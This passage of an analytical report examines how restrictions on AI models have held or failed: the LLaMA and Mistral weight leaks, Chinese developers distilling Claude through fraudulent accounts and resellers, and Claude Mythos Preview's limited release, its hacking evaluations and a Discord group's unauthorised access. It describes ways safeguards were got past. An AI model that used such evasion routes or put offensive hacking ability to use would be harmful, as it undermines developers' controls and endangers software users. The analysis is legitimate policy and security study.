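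Also on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* that they could turn LLaMA into a chatbot for less than $600. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used these as examples for OpenAI's hosted model text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this material for three hours on eight rented GPUs, for less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

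The comparison was small, as the researchers acknowledged, and Alpaca made up facts more often than the model it imitated. But the project was an early example of distillation, even though OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models to develop competing ones. The Stanford group used LLaMA under Meta's research licence, so it didn't depend on the leak, but it published its data and training recipe. Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could then repeat the training without spending the first $500.

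The online demo of Alpaca closed on 21 March, less than a week after it opened, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The Stanford researchers cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the code stayed public. In *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023), Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, compared the burst of activity around LLaMA with the first weeks of Stable Diffusion.

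On 6 June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They also wrote that when a user asked for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and offering access through an API.

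Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, giving the weights to anyone who accepted the licence. The leak may have made the decision easier, but Meta had other reasons. It said it could improve its tools by seeing how others used them, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Meta was also behind OpenAI at the time, so releasing the weights did not mean giving up a lead.

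### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

Llama 2 soon became the basis for another restricted model. Mistral wanted to start work quickly with a few selected customers, so it retrained Llama 2 and gave them the result. Around 28 January 2024, according to Gao (2024), a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day.

Nobody outside Mistral could be sure what the model was. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected the company of leaking it as a publicity stunt, since Mistral often released models with little explanation. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model.

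The model performed well for one that its maker called old. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. In some it beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that customers could use only through Mistral's servers. The copy was still useful after compression, so giving customers a quantised version protected the model less than it might seem to.

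Mensch reacted mildly, opening a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page titled *Might consider attribution*. Some users there treated the leak as a joke, and one asked him to publish the complete version now that the model had leaked. Another user angrily called the model stolen and blamed people with that attitude for driving developers away from open-source work.

### Copies on customers' servers

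Some businesses want to run a model on their own machines for the same reasons that make open weights attractive, such as keeping their records private. A developer that agrees to this can still choose its customers, but it relies on each customer to guard the model file, including engineers, contractors and system administrators the developer has never met.

For this reason the number of customers is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose that ten customers each hold a copy, that 20 people at each customer can access the file, and that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A developer that counted only the ten customers, and gave each a one-in-a-thousand chance, would estimate about 1%. With 1,000 approved researchers, each as likely to leak as the people above, the chance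 would be about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why a model can leak even when the developer chooses its customers carefully.

A contract gives a developer more protection than Meta had with its research licence, because the developer knows every customer, can demand security measures and can sue. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output, may help prove where a copy came from. Contracts and watermarks may discourage leaks but cannot reverse them.

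Perhaps unintentionally, Mistral also limited its loss by supplying customers with an old model. Mensch indicated that the company had made progress since. A developer that supplies only models it could accept being published loses some revenue if one leaks, but keeps its lead. This works for commercial secrets but is much less reassuring when the developer is worried about misuse, because an attacker can do the same damage with a leaked model even if the developer has a newer one.

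### Replication and leaks compared

| Model | What the developer restricted | What ended the restriction | How long it held | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Full weights, training code and data | Two students published an equivalent on 22 August 2019 | 189 days | Published the full model on 5 November 2019 |
| LLaMA | Weights, which only approved researchers could download | Someone posted the files on 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Requested takedowns, then published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 |
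| Mistral's "miqu" | Weights, which only selected customers received | A customer's employee posted the files around 28 January 2024 | About six months at most, since Llama 2 came out in July 2023 | Confirmed the leak and raised the matter of attribution |

Replication took far longer than the LLaMA leak and required money and work. It also produced a different model, which others had to test to find out how close it was to the original. Someone who downloads leaked weights gets the developer's own model at once, and the only technical skill the leaker needs is uploading a file.

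Meta and Mistral would have avoided their leaks if they had kept the weights on their own servers. Because both gave out files, their leaks provide little evidence about how well a restriction holds when the developer never does so. Keeping the weights in-house would have made it harder for approved researchers to examine LLaMA's inner workings, and Mistral's customers would have had to send it their data.

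Gokaslan and Cohen never had OpenAI's weights, so better security would not have stopped them. OpenAI could have made their work harder by saying less about its training data, and the Grover team could have done so by keeping its code private. Either step might have delayed them by some weeks or months, but it would also have hindered every researcher who wanted to check or build on the results. The students had already tried and failed to get more details from OpenAI, and they managed without them.

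Leaks can also make developers less willing to share. Biderman thought the LLaMA leak would damage trust between companies and the academics who depend on them for access, making it harder for people to release models at all. Meta responded to the leak by becoming more open, but a company that feared misuse might well share less.

### What harm followed

The harms that OpenAI feared in February 2019 had not visibly occurred by November. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. Misuse was still possible in principle. An OpenAI partner at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and found that they could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat.

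Reactions to the LLaMA leak followed a similar pattern. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long been forecasting a wave of malicious use of language models and that there seemed to be no documented cases. The Verge quoted them on 8 March, only five days after the leak, so the lack of cases was mostly evidence about earlier models. Three months later, the examples in the senators' letter were still modest: people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Alpaca had given incorrect and troubling answers. In Mistral's case, the obvious harm was to the company itself.

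The record may be thin partly because this kind of misuse is hard to see, since the output looks much like other text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. If it were equally accurate on human writing, and a model had written 1% of a million posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. About five out of six flags would be false. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The absence of known cases is therefore some evidence against widespread abuse, but it cannot rule out scattered fraud or propaganda.

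Even if GPT-2 did no harm, that would be weak evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Its main danger was making deceptive text cheaper to produce, but people could already write such text themselves, so the marginal risk was low. When OpenAI published the full model, it warned that misuse would become more likely if such systems became more reliable and coherent, which they have since done.

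The type of harm has also changed. A propagandist needs many readers to believe a false article, and each of them can doubt it. An attacker whose model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software may need to succeed only once, and the victims may have no chance to notice. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it could find flaws of this kind.

Clark came to see GPT-2 partly as a warning against overconfidence. In June 2024 Willison quoted him on the danger of basing present policy on "imagined future risks" when it is hard to know how severe they will be. This caution is fair and applies to anyone who confidently predicts what a model will do before its release. But developers can now test much of what OpenAI had to imagine in 2019. They can measure whether a model finds and exploits software flaws before deciding who gets access, though they still have to guess who would use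 that ability and how often.

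## Claude in China: a regional ban and training on its outputs

Meta and Mistral lost control of their models after giving out the files. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keeps the weights to itself and offers most of the models as a hosted service. It bars people in China and Chinese-controlled companies from using the service. According to Anthropic, several Chinese developers have used it anyway and trained their own models on Claude's answers.

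### The regional ban

Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) explained that Anthropic already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but their foreign subsidiaries could still sign up. The Decoder cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies were increasingly setting up subsidiaries in Singapore to get around such controls. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a country.

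Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and their subsidiaries abroad may be no freer to refuse. Products built with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. The last reason is both political and commercial, since Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models, including by distillation, and then compete with American firms.

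The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which called it the first time a major American AI company had openly excluded customers because of who owned them. The ban may also help the companies it targets. Dawn noted that the absence of OpenAI's products, which are also unavailable in China, has encouraged the growth of local models.

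### The February 2026 disclosure

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

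The campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools, and agentic reasoning, or working through a long task with little supervision. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Moonshot was interested in image analysis and in models that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

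The developers mostly reached Claude through resellers, which ran large networks of accounts and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning an account achieved little because another soon replaced it. Each request also looked harmless by itself, and only the repetition across hundreds of accounts revealed the distillation.

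Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which rested on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and observations by other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. The data for Moonshot matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence.

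OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a submission to the US House Select Committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation, and had used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models. Both companies compete with the accused firms, but it is less likely that all three companies misread their own traffic than that one did.

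### Larger campaigns later in the year

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. The letter gave a figure of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. On 10 September, Anthropic published a much longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

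| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
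| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | |

In July, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times its total for February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The September figure for Alibaba is five times the figure in the June letter, even though the two periods largely overlap, so any of these counts may be well below the true number.

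By then some developers were also collecting Claude's answers to other people's questions. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the forwarded requests contained passwords and confidential company documents. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. Anthropic can close the accounts used to collect such transcripts, but it can't recover the ones already sold.

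Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Distillation requires many answers from the model, which a developer without access can't collect. Limiting a model to approved users therefore protects it against distillation much better than a regional ban on a public service does, at least while those users are few and honest.

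### What one model learns from another

Strictly speaking, distillation trains one language model to match the probabilities that another assigns to every possible next token, or word fragment. Claude's customers receive only the text it generates, not these probabilities. The Chinese developers therefore had to train on finished text, which carries less information per answer, though this is commonly called distillation too.

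A model trained on Claude's outputs has its own weights and never receives Claude's, so even perfect security against weight theft would not prevent this kind of training. The model also has its own size, knowledge and faults, and it runs on servers that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic can ban Alibaba's accounts, but a ban would not undo any training that has already happened.

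Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. If this holds generally, blocking questions about weapons and hacking is not enough to keep those abilities from spreading.

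Claude's filters and account bans don't carry over to a model trained on its outputs, and that model learns Claude's trained refusals only if its developer includes examples of them. The developer can also add its own limits. DeepSeek, for instance, asked Claude for politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

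Distillation also loses some ability, particularly when the second model is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the smallest distilled model scored 28.9%. On MATH, an easier set of problems, they scored 97.3% and 83.9%. Asia Times reported that a White House memo on distillation acknowledged that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

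### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic maintains that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". If the agencies are right, preventing distillation would make American restrictions last much longer.

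In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April, Epoch AI considered how AI developers keep up with rivals that have ten times more computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch expects better research to give the smaller developers little advantage, because the richer companies also employ excellent researchers and can run more experiments. Copying published ideas helps both sides. Distillation mainly helps the followers, and Epoch tentatively concludes that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

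The amount of text seems large enough for distillation. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Nathan Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. At 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 1.5 billion tokens, and the 151 million attributed to Alibaba come to about 1.5 trillion. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence about MiniMax than about DeepSeek.

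A rough calculation converts this into time. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders' effective computing (their computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows tenfold each year. A developer with a tenth as much is then 12 months behind. If distillation makes its computing go three times as far, the shortfall drops to a factor of 3.3 and the lag to about six months. If the gain is only 1.5 times, the lag is about ten months. On these assumptions, distillation could account for between about a sixth and half of the catching up.

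The essay also gives two reasons to expect less from distillation. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, and good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a developer still has to build its own systems. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that China's lead in open models also owes much to excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models.

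The agencies offer little support for the word "core". They list models and abilities that each company targeted, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither their advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Some details are also odd. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 by mid-2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic released them later that year. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

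The evidence suggests that distillation has shortened the lag by some months. It is unlikely to be the main reason China has strong models, since a company needs skilled researchers and a good model of its own to do much with Claude's answers.

### Denials and double standards

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, but the Chinese government has since responded on the industry's behalf. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" and threatened countermeasures,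 according to The Washington Times (2026).

The denial is hard to reconcile with Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese developers were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on American models' output. The report, published in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

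Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts, breach of its terms and evasion of the regional ban. Many people were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle authors' lawsuit accusing it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Just Security replies that American courts can deal with copyright claims, and that the US government has its own interest in keeping abilities gained through distillation from China's military.

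The charge of hypocrisy matters for deciding who deserves protection, but it has little to do with whether a restriction lasts, because a model learns just as much from answers obtained lawfully as from answers obtained by fraud.

### Making distillation harder, and who else pays

Anthropic first responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. The company shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Banning accounts one at a time had worked badly, so by September Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation instead. For example, after it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Users who show signs of reselling Claude or connecting from an excluded country may now have to prove their identity.

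Other measures make the answers less useful for training. According to Anthropic, Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. New API accounts can't alter the earlier part of a conversation, which people had done to make Claude reveal more. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that by October the company had also tightened the separation between its older and newer models.

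Strong safeguards on one model can lead companies to distil another instead, so competing developers depend on one another's defences. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model. It gave up when the safeguards got in the way and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought were less protected.

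These measures also affect people who have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters often used such accounts. Researchers who study how a model reasons now see less of its reasoning, and programmers with new accounts lose some freedom to edit conversations. If companies follow the agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, customers who are wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing why.

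The restriction also puts developers that obey the terms of service at a disadvantage to those willing to use false accounts. Sequoia Capital points out that a Western developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's open Kimi model when building its own model, Inkling, but could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way.

### Government action

Just Security argues that technical defences can't stop distillation on their own, because companies stand to gain a great deal from it and lose little beyond their accounts if caught. It proposes export restrictions first, then sanctions if they continue.

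The US government has so far moved more slowly. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The White House issued its memo the day after the vote. In August, senators from both parties introduced a similar bill (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill's aim but warns that without changes it could discourage legitimate research.

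By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for distillation. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, but that did not stop it from training on Claude's answers.

The best sign that the countermeasures work came in late November, though it rests on one anonymous source. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date partly because the safeguards against distillation had become more effective (Reuters, in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Future delays will be harder to attribute to the safeguards, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects its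 usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

Z.ai has kept releasing models in the meantime. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights.

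## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected partners only

Distillation works on models that outsiders can query freely. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company offered it only to organisations that look after important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Fortune* had already reported the model's existence after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

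### The terms of Project Glasswing

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own programs and in open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could use it but had no copy of the weights.

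Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, it wanted to give defenders time to prepare, because it expected other developers to reach the same level before long.

### What the model could do

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did both with almost no human help. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to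 complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

The improvement in writing exploits was especially large. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Willison (2026) quoted this comparison in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* and judged the restriction a reasonable trade-off, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity.

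The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's prices for partners.

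Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack, which involved industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. AISI published these results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

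In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a linear trend to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on trend would have reached its score in about November 2026.

### Doubts about the danger

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was exceptional. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. He also thought something was wrong with Anthropic's data and objected that the company would not release the details. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing".

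The doubts are most convincing about the model's ability to find flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already picked out the right piece of code. But when the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on the whole program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools they had used before.

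Money may also explain some of the results. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. Project Glasswing's free credits paid for a lot of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. It raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves defenders time. This suggests that public models already gave defenders much of what they needed, and that Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to turn flaws into working attacks. If so, doubts about the model's advantage in finding flaws weaken the claim that partners received something unique more than they weaken the case for restricting it.

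### Unapproved use from the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group used the model regularly, but for harmless tasks such as "building simple websites". One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE).

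David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, said "It was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. As with Mistral's customers, the number of people with access mattered more than the number of companies. Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have broken in, but the Discord group's success is not direct evidence of that.

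The group had only hosted access to the model, although news reports called the incident a leak. Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA or Mistral's model, the group had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

More worryingly, the group had used the model for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. A developer can watch how people use a hosted model, but this helps only if it notices unauthorized users in time. If the group had been looking for flaws in other people's software, it could have kept whatever it found after losing access.

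### Who was left waiting

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure, did not have access to Mythos Preview at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this on the same day as Bloomberg's story about the Discord group. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency explained the delay.

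In late April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access, on national security grounds. On 2 June, after consulting the government, the company nevertheless announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

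CISA got full access to Mythos in June, about two months after the launch, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it (Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026)). By early July the agency was using Mythos to check government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

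After the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Those without access could still use public models and install partners' patches, but they could not search their own systems for vulnerabilities with the best tool available.

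### GPT-5.5 comes close

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

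Ten attempts are too few to separate models this close. A model with a true success rate of 30% will succeed twice or fewer in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. The gap was wider in the AISI results from May, when the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed six or more times in only about 5% of such tests.

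Epoch AI explains that the early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to tell GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend. It came close to Mythos Preview within weeks but did not fully match it.

OpenAI also restricted access to this ability. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and only vetted defenders could use versions with fewer of them. Anthropic's partners had lost much of their advantage, but an attacker still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards or Anthropic's vetting. Some sceptics noted that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. That may mean its safeguards worked, attackers were slow to use it, or the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

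### Many flaws found, few patched

With competitors so close, defenders needed to find and fix flaws quickly. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed in total.

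Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more detailed. It searched more than 1,000 projects itself and has kept a public count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | High or critical flaws, 22 May 2026 | Flaws of any severity, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported a possible flaw | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People checked it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
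| Anthropic or a security firm told the maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 | 629 |

Some reports skipped a stage because Anthropic sent them to maintainers without an independent check. In November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, and some may be false alarms. The November column also includes flaws that other Claude models found.

The model found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch, which protects only the users who install it. Many maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

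Anthropic also gave less troubling reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most of the reports were recent, maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But the share patched was still low in November, at 12% of all reported flaws, compared with 14% of the serious ones in May. This suggests that the backlog lasted beyond the first few weeks, though it doesn't prove that patching slowed down, because the two groups differ and new reports kept arriving.

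In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably includes only flaws that maintainers had patched, so it gives little idea of how long the others will take.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they do not have to wait for volunteers or go through a disclosure process. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which then ran on a public model, Opus 4.7. The restriction therefore probably helped large companies with their own security staff the most.

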